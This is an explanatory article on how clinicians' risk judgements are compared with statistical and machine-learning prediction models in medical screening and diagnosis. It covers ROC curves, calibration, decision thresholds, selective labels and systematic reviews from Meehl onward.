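# Clinicians' risk judgements and statistical models in medical screening: how they are compared and what the comparisons show

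## What is compared when clinicians and models predict disease

A clinician who orders a test, refers a patient or calls a shadow on a scan suspicious has made a risk judgement, which is an estimate, often unspoken, of the chance that the patient has a disease or will get one. A statistical model produces the same kind of estimate from a formula fitted to the records of earlier patients. Some models are short scores that a nurse can add up on paper from age, blood pressure and a few laboratory values. Others are machine-learning systems that use a whole medical record or an image. Researchers can compare a clinician's and a model's estimates for the same patients with what happened to those patients. There are several ways to measure which estimates were better, and a clinician can do better than a model on one measure and worse on another.

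### Screening, diagnosis and prognosis

Screening aims to find people at higher risk in an apparently healthy population, according to *Screening*, a page from the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO). Diagnosis starts from a complaint, such as chest pain or a lump, and the clinician looks for its cause. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) estimates that thousands of people are screened for roughly every one examined because of symptoms, and it stresses that a screening test can only suggest how likely cancer is. Prognosis concerns future events, such as a heart attack within ten years.

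Screening overlaps with both diagnosis and prognosis. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram judges whether cancer is present now, while a routine heart check estimates future risk. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a set of rules for reporting prediction models, uses a simpler division into diagnostic models, which predict whether a condition is present, and prognostic models, which predict whether it will occur. It applies the same rules to regression and machine learning.

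Studies comparing clinicians with models come from all of these settings, and each needs to be labelled with its setting because accuracy measured in one may not hold in another. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of a family doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection. In one study, of 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, the test correctly identified 97% of the infected patients and 97% of the controls. If 10% of the doctor's own patients with coughs and colds have a bacterial infection, those figures imply that a positive result is right 78% of the time. In a second study, in the general population, the test correctly identified 72% of people with an infection and 92% of those without, which lowers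 the 78% to 50%. The first study had left out most of the borderline patients, who are harder to classify. There is no obvious reason why clinicians' accuracy would not be affected in the same way.

### A prediction and a decision

A prediction is a probability, such as a 12% chance that a patient has cancer. A decision-maker turns it into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to refer the patient, by applying a threshold, the level of risk above which they act. A model usually supplies the probability, and someone else sets the threshold. For clinicians, usually only the decision is known, because medical records show whom they tested but seldom what risk they had in mind. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) separates measures of the probabilities from measures of the decisions. Much confusion in this field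 comes from mixing the two.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 50 have a disease. A clinician flags 130 of the 1,000 for further tests, and 30 of those flagged have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician flags | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Clinician does not flag | 20 | 850 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of ill people whom the clinician flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the clinician flags, here 100 of 950, or 10.5%. Many papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, or 89.5%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill, here 30 of 130, or 23%.

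Both rates are calculated from patients grouped by their true condition, which nobody knows at the time of screening. The predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, which is what a worried patient would want to know. It also depends heavily on how common the disease is. If this clinician moved to a clinic where half the patients are ill and both rates stayed the same, the predictive value would rise from 23% to about 85% without any gain in skill.

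The share of people classified correctly is a poor summary of performance. The clinician classifies 880 people in 1,000 correctly, but a colleague who flagged nobody would classify 950 correctly while missing all 50 people with the disease.

### Ranking: the ROC curve and the AUC

The clinician's two rates make a single point on a graph. A model gives each person a risk, so researchers can vary the threshold and record both rates at each setting. With the threshold at zero, the model flags everyone and both rates are 100%. When the threshold is higher than every predicted risk, it flags nobody and both fall to 0%. The line through all these points is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

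A model's sensitivity and false-positive rate can change greatly with the risk threshold. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) tabulates both rates for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a threshold of 6%, ADNEX catches 98% of the malignant tumours and wrongly flags 39% of the benign ones. In the same women, the figures are 93% and 20% at a threshold of 20%, and 76% and 10% at a threshold of 50%. A reported sensitivity of 93% therefore means little without the threshold.

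A clinician can be compared with a model by where the clinician's point falls relative to the model's curve. If the point lies below the curve, then at some threshold the model would have caught more cases with the same number of false alarms. If a study instead fixes one threshold for the model, and the clinician catches fewer cases but also raises fewer false alarms, the two rates alone do not show which predicts better.

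The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarises the whole curve in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy person. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures discrimination, the ability to rank ill people above healthy ones.

The example of 1,000 people contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. Going by the flags alone, the clinician puts 25,500 in the right order and 2,000 in the wrong order, and leaves 20,000 tied because both people got a flag or neither did. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.75. If the clinician had written down a percentage for each person, most of those ties would have been broken, presumably more often the right way than the wrong way. A study that compares a model's AUC with one calculated from clinicians' yes-or-no decisions therefore puts the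 clinicians at a disadvantage.

### Calibration

Ranking does not measure whether the stated risks are accurate. Calibration is the agreement between stated risks and how often disease occurs. Of the people given a 10% risk, for example, about 10% should have the disease. Suppose the clinician had put the average risk of the 130 flagged people at 40%. That would imply 52 cases, but there were 30, so the judgement would be badly miscalibrated. The ranking could still be good, since disease is ten times as common among the people flagged (23%) as among those not flagged (20 of 870, or 2.3%). Conversely, a clinician who gave all 1,000 people a risk of 5% would be exactly right on average, but the estimates would not help in choosing whom to test.

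Because the AUC depends only on the order of the risks, it cannot detect this kind of error. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing every risk from a prostate cancer model by ten. The AUC does not change, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and declines a biopsy he should have.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two formulas used in Britain to predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which other researchers had tested on the records of two million patients. The AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated while NICE Framingham overstated the risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham,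 despite its slightly higher AUC, would select 206. The most direct evidence on how often clinicians make the same mistake comes from studies that ask them to estimate risk as a percentage for written cases.

### Where a threshold comes from

A threshold expresses a view about which error is worse. Suppose that missing a case is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, and let *p* be a patient's risk. Flagging does harm only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × 1. Not flagging does harm only if the patient is ill, at an expected cost of *p* × 9. Flagging is the better choice when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. In general, if *H* is the harm of a false alarm and *B* the benefit of catching a case rather than missing it, the threshold is

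*H* / (*H* + *B*).

Wynants and colleagues apply this formula to ovarian tumours, scoring each outcome by the percentage of women who die or suffer serious harm. They assign 95 to a missed cancer, 15 to a cancer found and treated (treatment does not save everyone and can itself cause harm) and 5 to an unnecessary operation. The benefit of finding a cancer is then 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), about 6%.

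The formula assumes that the risks are calibrated. It also shows that the data alone can't determine the threshold, which depends on the harms of wrong decisions. Those harms vary with how dangerous the next step is, how well treatment works, how long the waiting list is and what the patient cares about. Vickers and colleagues contrast a younger patient with children at school, who wants any dangerous cancer found early, with an older one whose doctor doubts that early detection would help. Two careful doctors could agree on the risk in both cases and still act differently. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries, surveyed for the ADNEX guidance, gave answers from 5% to 40% when asked what risk would justify the more extensive operation. A clinician who chooses 5% accepts 19 needless operations for each cancer properly treated, while one who chooses 40% accepts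 three for every two.

A second clinician assessing the same 1,000 people might flag only 60, of whom 22 are ill. The true positive rate drops to 44% and the false positive rate to 4%. This clinician may rank the patients exactly as the first one does but require a higher risk before flagging anyone. If so, the 70 people whom only the first clinician flags include 8 with the disease, a risk of about 11%. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging is 10%, and the first clinician is right to flag those 70. If it is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25% and the second clinician is right not to flag them. At that ratio, the first clinician's flags do slightly more harm than flagging nobody, because 20 missed cases at three points each plus 100 false alarms at one point each total 160, against 150 for missing all 50 cases.

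A clinician who overstates every risk by the same factor as before (40% for a true 23%) will estimate a true risk of 6% as 10%. If this clinician acts at a threshold of 10%, they will flag the same patients as a perfectly calibrated colleague whose threshold is 6%. Their decisions will be identical, although the first clinician has misjudged the risks and the second has made a value judgement about when to act.

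### What the clinician can see and the model cannot

The clinician and the model usually have different facts to work from. Private information means facts about the patient that the clinician can use and the model cannot, such as how ill the person looks, how they answer a question, or a piece of history that nobody typed into the record.

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) give the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to admit or send home a patient with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine recorded items, including blood values, blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted. The score leaves out blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The electronic record may not mention them either, but the doctor can ask whether the patient takes them.

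Doctors admitted 86% of 3,617 such patients. They caught 99% of those who went on to have a bad outcome, with a false positive rate of 76%. A bad outcome meant urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have caught 98%, with a false positive rate of 67%. On these figures, the score looks at least as good as the doctors.

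Alur and colleagues then paired patients who were identical on all nine items. Any formula that uses only those items must give both patients in a pair the same risk. The researchers then checked what would happen if the doctors' two decisions in each pair were swapped. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping would have made the decisions worse in 42, better in 2 and no different in the rest. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine items, the first two numbers should have been about equal. In a follow-up on the same patients, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues found that, at most values of the total score, the doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes among patients with the same score.

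So a clinician can have private information and still predict no better than a formula overall, perhaps by weighing the recorded facts badly or inconsistently. What counts as private information also depends on the model. If the score included a question about blood thinners, the doctors may lose some of their advantage. The outcome measure is not quite neutral either, since a patient must be in hospital to have urgent treatment there. A specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually made the later decision to treat, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A more serious form of the problem, called selective labels, occurs when the clinician's choice determines whether anyone learns the truth, as when only patients sent for a test get a diagnosis.

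### Three questions for the evidence

When a clinician and a model flag different people, a comparison should check whether the clinician's probabilities are calibrated and whether the clinician has information about these patients that the model does not use. It should also check whether the decisions differ because the clinician predicts less accurately or only because the clinician uses a different threshold for acting.

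Few study designs can answer all three questions. Asking clinicians for percentages tests calibration directly, but if the cases are on paper, everyone has the same facts, so the effect of private information can't be measured. Hospital records show real decisions by doctors who have met the patient, but they rarely contain a probability, so a low threshold and an overestimate of risk can look the same.

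## Theory: how information and thresholds combine in a screening decision

When a clinician's decisions are worse than a statistical model's, the clinician may have misjudged the risks or may only have used a different threshold for acting. To separate these explanations, researchers need a model of how clinicians decide. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) set one out in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* to compare Chinese doctors with an algorithm that predicts abnormal births.

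### The model

Each patient has recorded features, *x*, which the doctor and the machine can both use, and private information, *u*, which only the doctor has. The machine turns the record into a risk, *m*(*x*), and flags the patient when

*m*(*x*) > *c*.

Doctor *j* makes a risk judgement, *q*ⱼ(*x*, *u*), and flags the patient when

*q*ⱼ(*x*, *u*) > *c*ⱼ.

The subscripts mean that doctors may differ in how they judge risk and how much risk they tolerate. Both *m* and *q*ⱼ may be wrong. The true risk is *p*(*x*) given only the record and *p*(*x*, *u*) given everything the doctor can see. If a doctor ignores age or makes too much of a cough, for example, *q*ⱼ differs from *p*(*x*, *u*). The questions about calibration, private information and thresholds concern *q*ⱼ, *u* and *c*ⱼ respectively.

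This applies if doctors decide as if they had compared a risk with a threshold, even if they don't think in probabilities. A higher threshold can offset overstated risks, so a point on the ROC graph cannot show whether the doctor's probabilities are calibrated.

Feng and colleagues also assume that doctors do not change how they judge risk during the study, which is plausible if they seldom hear how their patients fared. They further assume that each doctor applies a single threshold to all of their patients, and much of what follows depends on this assumption.

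### When a doctor must match or beat the machine

If a doctor uses all the information correctly, so that *q*ⱼ(*x*, *u*) = *p*(*x*, *u*), the doctor's point must lie on or above the machine's ROC curve, whatever threshold the doctor has chosen. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that flagging everyone whose true risk exceeds a fixed level catches at least as many cases as any rule with the same number of false alarms. The machine's rule is one of these, because the doctor could copy it by ignoring *u*. If the two rules have the same false positive rate but disagree about some patients, the doctor catches more cases.

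Suppose that 100 patients have identical records, a model gives each of them a 10% risk of a disease, and 10 of them have it. The doctor who meets them notices that 20 look ill, and those 20 include 7 of the 10 cases. The risk is therefore 35% for the patients who look ill (7 of 20) and 3.75% for the rest (3 of 80). The model is still perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell the two groups apart. If it flagged 20 of the 100 at random, it would find two cases on average, while the doctor finds seven by flagging the 20 who look ill.

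This knowledge helps only if it changes a decision. At any threshold between 3.75% and 35%, the doctor flags one group but not the other. At a threshold of 2%, the doctor and the model both flag all 100 patients, and at 50% neither flags anyone.

Doctors with private information can also predict far worse than a model that lacks it, if they misinterpret the recorded data. Feng and colleagues simulated 2,000 doctors with 300 patients each, where the chance of disease depended on two recorded features and one private one. In the simulation, 750 doctors weighed all three correctly, and the other 1,250 took one of the recorded features as a sign of health when it was a sign of disease. The variances used in the simulation imply that the mistaken doctors' score has a correlation of 0.07 with the correct score, compared with 0.72 for a score that uses only the two recorded features and weighs them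 correctly.

No rule based on *x* alone can beat the curve of the true risk *p*(*x*), so a doctor whose point is above that curve must have private information. But a doctor could be above the curve of a poor model just by making better use of the same record.

### Why a point below the curve is worse

Suppose a machine's ROC curve is TPR = √FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Among 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. A doctor flags 25% of the healthy patients and 40% of the ill ones, which puts the doctor below the curve. The machine could operate at any of the other settings in the table.

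| | False positive rate | True positive rate | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 25% | 40% | 225 | 60 |
| Machine, same false positive rate | 25% | 50% | 225 | 50 |
| Machine, intermediate threshold | 20% | 44.7% | 180 | 55 |
| Machine, same true positive rate | 16% | 40% | 144 | 60 |
| Machine, high threshold | 9% | 30% | 81 | 70 |

If a false alarm costs *a*, a missed case costs *b*, and a share π of patients are ill, the expected cost per patient is

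(1 − π) × FPR × *a* + π × (1 − TPR) × *b*.

At false positive rates from 16% to 25%, the machine has no more false alarms and no more missed cases than the doctor, and fewer of at least one. Its cost is therefore lower for any positive *a* and *b*. In this sense the curve dominates the doctor's point, so researchers don't have to decide how bad each error is.

Outside that range, the comparison again depends on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. At the high threshold in the last row, the machine raises 144 fewer false alarms than the doctor but misses 10 more cases. It is better than the doctor there only if a missed case is less than 14.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

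Dominance describes average performance, so the doctor may still be right about a particular patient when the machine is wrong. A doctor's underlying rates are also hard to measure. If 15 of a doctor's 300 patients are ill and the doctor's true positive rate is 40%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 13 percentage points. The doctor's measured performance could therefore fall well above or below the curve by chance, so Feng and colleagues built formal tests of whether the evidence justifies replacing a doctor.

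### The averaging error

Many studies compare a model with the average of several doctors, which can be misleading even with unlimited data. Suppose two doctors see similar patients, and for both groups the model's true positive rate (TPR) is the square root of its false positive rate (FPR). One doctor uses a high threshold and flags 4% of healthy patients and 20% of ill ones. The other uses a lower threshold and flags 36% and 60%. Both are exactly on the model's curve, since √0.04 = 0.20 and √0.36 = 0.60. Their average is an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 40%. At that FPR the model's TPR is 44.7%, so averaging makes the doctors look worse than the model, although neither predicts worse than it does.

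This happens because the ROC curve of a correct model bends downwards, so the average of different points on the curve lies beneath it (Jensen's inequality). If one clinic ran the machine at the cautious setting and another at the freer one, their combined results would also be 20% and 40%, below the machine's own curve.

The gap still matters if a missed case is equally bad in both clinics, because the two doctors could then agree on one threshold and catch 44.7% of cases with no more false alarms in total. This gain would come from the agreement, not from better prediction.

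Oakden-Rayner and Palmer had already described this point for medical AI in *Docs are ROCs* (2020) when Feng and colleagues wrote that it seemed to have gone "largely unnoticed by the literature". *Docs are ROCs* cites a systematic review in which at least 70% of the publications comparing people with AI reported simple averages of sensitivity or specificity, or measures derived from them. Instead of averaging, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fit a summary ROC curve through the points of many doctors, as statisticians do in meta-analysis with the points of many studies.

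They applied this to a much-cited 2017 skin cancer study in which Esteva and colleagues compared a neural network with 22 dermatologists. The average dermatologist fell below the network's ROC curve, but only 4 of the 22 were worse than this supposed average. The dermatologists' summary curve had an AUC of 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), against 0.94 for the network.

The correction does not always put the doctors ahead. For a study of pneumonia on chest X-rays, the summary AUC was 0.73 for the radiologists and 0.77 for the model. With only four radiologists, the confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.83, too wide to support the original claim that the model was significantly better. The summary AUCs are rough, because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of their data off published graphs and a fitted curve estimates performance in regions where no doctor operated. But the downward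 bias in the simple averages follows from the shape of the curve.

### Thresholds that vary from patient to patient

The same problem can arise with a single doctor. Suppose a doctor knows the model's risks exactly but is stricter on some days than on others, for reasons unrelated to the patients' health. Feng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this doctor's point lies strictly below the curve.

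The variation may also be deliberate, since a missed cancer can matter more for one patient than for another. In the model, the threshold then depends on the patient and is written *c*ⱼ(*x*, *u*). If it can vary without limit, any point below the curve is consistent with perfect prediction, because some pattern of thresholds would always justify the decisions.

Feng and colleagues give an extreme example, with no private information. Let *x* be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the true risk be *p*(*x*) = *x*. The doctor knows every patient's risk exactly and uses these thresholds:

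- 0 for patients with *x* below 1/4,
- 2(*x* − 1/4) for patients with *x* between 1/4 and 3/4,
- 1 for patients with *x* above 3/4.

Everyone in the lowest quarter is above the threshold of zero, so the doctor flags them all. In the middle range, *x* exceeds the threshold of 2(*x* − 1/4) only when *x* is below 1/2. Nobody in the top quarter exceeds the threshold of 1. The doctor therefore flags the half of patients with the lowest risk.

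The paper mistakenly gives the joint probabilities, 1/8 and 3/8, as the true and false positive rates. The share of all patients who are ill and whom the doctor flags is the integral of *x* from 0 to 1/2, or 1/8. The share who are healthy and whom the doctor flags is 1/2 − 1/8, or 3/8. Half of all patients are ill and half are healthy, so dividing each share by 1/2 gives a true positive rate of 1/4 and a false positive rate of 3/4. The argument still holds with these rates. Flagging patients by tossing a coin would give equal rates, so a doctor with perfect knowledge of the risks appears to do much worse than chance.

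Nobody would defend those particular thresholds. A point below the curve is evidence of poor prediction only to the extent that the thresholds that could otherwise explain it are implausible. Feng and colleagues rule out such explanations by assuming that each doctor uses a single threshold. Economists who estimate doctors' skill and thresholds separately also have to make restrictive assumptions. A point above the curve of a correct model shows that the doctor has information the model lacks. This inference requires no such assumptions, because no choice of thresholds can make up for missing information.

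### Selective labels

All these comparisons assume that researchers know who was ill, but often they know this only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. This is called the problem of selective labels, where a "label" is the recorded outcome from which a model learns. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) link it to verification bias, the distortion in a test's measured accuracy when only some patients have the definitive examination. Medical statisticians have studied verification bias for decades.

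For example, suppose that of the 100 patients with identical records, the doctor tests the 20 who look ill and sends the other 80 home.

| | Look ill, tested | Look well, not tested | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| True cases | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Cases that researchers can see | 7 | unknown | 7 |
| True risk | 35% | 3.75% | 10% |

A model fitted to the tested patients will estimate the risk for people with this record at 35%, when the true figure is 10%. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the model estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1) instead of P(*Y* | *X*), where *Y* is the disease, *X* the record and *D* = 1 a human decision that reveals the outcome. Counting untested patients as healthy underestimates the risk at 7% and gives the doctor a true positive rate of 100%, when the doctor has in fact missed 3 cases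 in 10.

The error can even reverse the ranking of two groups by risk. Suppose the 100 patients all have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Another 100 patients have an abnormal ECG and a true risk of 20%, and a doctor tests all of them. Among tested patients, the risk is 35% with a normal ECG and 20% with an abnormal one, so a model trained on tested patients will predict a higher risk for patients with a normal ECG.

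Schubert and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. Among catheterised patients, the AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. They then applied the models to 65,854 visits without catheterisation or a stress test. For major cardiovascular events over the next 30 days, the AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than chance.

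A patient can have such an event without a missed blockage, so the change of outcome might explain some of the fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Schubert and colleagues also trained models on Chinese patients whose arteries had all been examined, and evaluated them on the same untested visits and the same 30-day events. Models trained to detect three overlapping categories of heart attack had AUCs between 0.680 and 0.709. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310.

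Researchers have several ways round selective labels, and each has a price:

- They can assume that, among patients with the same record, testing is unrelated to the true outcome. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that this "missing at random" assumption is enough to measure an algorithm's accuracy, provided every kind of patient has some chance of a test. It fails for the 100 patients, because the doctor chose whom to test by their appearance.
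- They can make no assumption about testing and report a range. For the 100 patients, the risk is between 7%, if no untested patient is ill, and 87%, if all of them are. Assuming that untested patients are at no greater risk than tested ones lowers the upper limit to 35%.
- They can learn from the experts' decisions where the experts are consistently confident, and from observed outcomes elsewhere, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes. A mistake that all the experts share then becomes part of the model.
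- They can use an outcome that becomes known whether or not anyone ordered a test, such as a later heart attack or the result of a pregnancy. The outcome may be only a rough stand-in for the disease.
- They can test everyone, or a random sample of the patients whom doctors would have left untested. This gives the clearest answer but is hard to justify when the test is invasive.
- They can compare doctors who see similar patients but test at different rates. The additional patients whom one doctor tests give an idea of what the other is missing, as long as chance largely decides which doctor a patient sees.
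- They can run a randomised trial in which some clinicians work with the model and others without it.

The trial works because randomisation gives both groups about the same number of ill people. If one group finds ten more cases, it also misses ten fewer, even though nobody knows how many either group missed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, describes a limit of this method. A trial can measure the difference between systems that people used, but researchers can usually obtain only upper and lower bounds for a system that nobody ran live.

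Private information makes the missing-at-random assumption, the most convenient of these solutions, unreliable. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, reweighting the tested patients according to the model's own inputs did not prevent the reversed ranking. Reweighting them by their true chance of being tested did prevent it, but calculating that chance required information the model lacked. So the more useful information doctors have that a model lacks, the harder it is to learn from their records.

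### Better information or a better rule

A doctor and a model differ in the information they use and in the rule that turns it into a decision. Zhang, Phillips and van der Laan (2026), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, separate these differences with a two-by-two table. One dimension is whether the decision uses only basic information or also a test result or an AI system's output. The other is whether it follows a reference rule, such as current practice, or the rule that would give the best average outcome with the same information. Each cell gives the average outcome if everyone were treated according to that combination of information and rule.

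Their framework concerns treatment, but it also applies to screening. In the earlier example of 100 patients, if a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Current practice in the example is to flag patients whose risk is above 20%. The cells show total harm, counting one point for each false alarm and 19 for each missed case.

| | Record only | Record and appearance |
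|---|---|---|
| Current rule (20% threshold) | 190 | 70 |
| Best rule (5% threshold) | 90 | 70 |

With the record alone, every patient has a risk of 10%. The current rule flags nobody and misses all 10 cases, while the best rule flags everyone and raises 90 false alarms. With appearance added, both rules flag the 20 patients who look ill, which leaves 13 false alarms and 3 missed cases.

Going from the worst cell to the best removes 120 points of harm, but how much of that is due to the better rule and how much to the added information depends on which change comes first. If the clinic improves the rule first, the rule removes 100 points and the information removes the other 20. If it adds the information first, the information removes all 120 and the better rule removes none. Zhang and colleagues write out both decompositions, and neither is more correct. A claim that a new test or model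 "adds" a certain benefit is therefore incomplete without a description of the rule clinicians were already following.

Strongly predictive information can also help patients little. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with synthetic data modelled on a trial of a drug for advanced bowel cancer, in which a mutation in the KRAS gene affects whether the drug works. KRAS status explained a good deal of the variation in benefit in the synthetic data. Choosing treatment by KRAS status instead of giving everyone the same treatment changed the recommendation for 52% of patients, the only ones who could contribute to any gain. Average survival rose by an estimated 12.6 days, with a confidence interval from 8 days lost to 33 gained. Adding KRAS status to a rule that could already use age, region and general fitness changed the recommendation for 21% of patients, and the estimated gain fell to 8.2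 days, again with an interval that included zero.

To estimate these cells from ordinary medical records, Zhang and colleagues have to assume that the recorded information accounts for every outcome-related reason why one patient got a treatment and another did not. A doctor who bases treatment on private information breaks that assumption, just as a doctor who bases testing on it breaks the missing-at-random assumption.

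Comparing a doctor with a model usually means comparing diagonally opposite cells. The doctor has richer information and a rule formed by habit and training, while the model has only the record and a rule fitted to data. In the example, the doctor's decisions lead to 70 points of harm and the model's to 90, but the difference of 20 doesn't separate the benefit of seeing the patient from the harm due to the doctor's threshold. To measure either one, a study has to fill in a third cell, for example by asking doctors to judge from the record alone or by adding their impressions to the model.

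## Systematic reviews of clinical judgement against statistical prediction

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician or a formula predicts better when both have the same facts. He separated collecting information about a person from combining it into a prediction, two jobs that clinicians usually do together. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl's question was only about combining. The formula could also use an interview or an impression of someone's mood, as long as somebody recorded it in a usable form. Meehl restricted the question to predictions with a short list of possible outcomes, and thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended problems.

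Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one counts, according to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. In one of these studies, Sarbin compared predictions of first-term marks for 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation fitted to earlier students. Counsellors had both numbers, several more tests, a long questionnaire and an interview with the student. The clerk's predictions had a correlation with the actual marks of 0.45 for men and 0.70 for women, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors' predictions. The differences were not significant, but the extra information had not made the counsellors more accurate than the clerk.

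Another study in the book more clearly separates collecting information from combining it. Skilled readers of case notes rated several features of each client after reading a first interview. A crude formula that combined their ratings correlated 0.52 with clients' later progress in a new sample of 47. When the same readers made their own predictions from the same interviews, they did no better than chance and disagreed with one another, so they could evidently recognise relevant features but not combine them into accurate predictions.

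Meehl was cautious about these results. He knew little about the skill of many of the clinicians, and only five studies reported each clinician's results separately. Some researchers had tested a formula on the same people whose data they had used to set its weights, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is. All but one of the studies examined predictions of reoffending, recovery from a major psychosis or success in training, which are very different from screening for disease.

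### From twenty studies to 136

In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that clinicians usually fail to beat a statistical formula even when they have facts that the formula lacks. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, quote the 1989 paper's claim that "access to additional information often does nothing to close the gap".

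Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). By "mechanical" they meant any fixed procedure that a computer could carry out, whether or not it had been fitted to data. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 46% of the studies and about equal in 48%, while clinicians were substantially better in 6%. Grove and colleagues counted a gap of about nine or ten percentage points as substantial, not the five given in Recht's summary. In 2006 Ægisdóttir and colleagues looked only at statistical formulas and found much the same in 48 comparisons.

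The usual summary, that formulas beat experts, is true on average, but in nearly half of the studies the two performed about equally well. The average also combines many fields, including parole and university admissions, so a doctor can learn little from it about whether to trust a chest pain score.

### What the medical reviews found

*Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies in which clinicians and models predicted the course of patients' illnesses. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians, with an interquartile range of 0.62 to 0.81 for both. Twenty-nine of the studies provided 124 direct comparisons of discrimination. Of these, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the model and 35 favoured the clinicians.

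| Review | Comparisons | Formula better | Similar | Clinician better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, many fields | 136 | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| 2006, statistical formulas only | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| 2024, medical prognosis | 124 | 25% | 47% | 28% |

The rows use different criteria, since Grove and colleagues classified results by the size of the gap and the medical review by statistical significance. Even so, the share of near-ties is nearly the same in the 2000 and 2024 reviews, at about half, and the reviews differ in their results for the other half.

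Models probably predict better in some settings and clinicians in others, even though the totals in the bottom row are similar. If the two had been equally good in every study, chance would have produced about three significant results for each side, not 31 and 35. Several comparisons often came from one study, so they are not independent, but the excess is large.

Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of the 41 studies they reviewed at high risk of bias. Only four studies compared calibration, and the models were better calibrated in those. This evidence is limited, but it agrees with what surgeons' estimates show.

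The main review for diagnosis is *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015). It covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons. Sanders and colleagues recorded how many patients the clinicians and the rule each classified as free of the disease, and what share of those patients actually had it.

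The rule and the clinicians missed a similar share of cases in 36 comparisons. In nine of those, the rule cleared more people, which would spare them further tests. The rule missed a smaller share in only two comparisons, and it flagged more people both times. It missed a larger share in eight, and it flagged fewer people in only two of those.

Sanders and colleagues think different thresholds probably explain the differences. This could be true even of the nine comparisons that seem to favour the rule. For example, the two hypothetical clinicians from earlier may have differed only in their thresholds. One cleared 870 of the 1,000 people, of whom 20 were ill (2.3%), and the stricter one cleared 940, of whom 28 were ill (3.0%). Many studies would be too small to distinguish 2.3% from 3.0%, so the stricter clinician would appear to clear more people just as safely, despite missing eight more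 cases.

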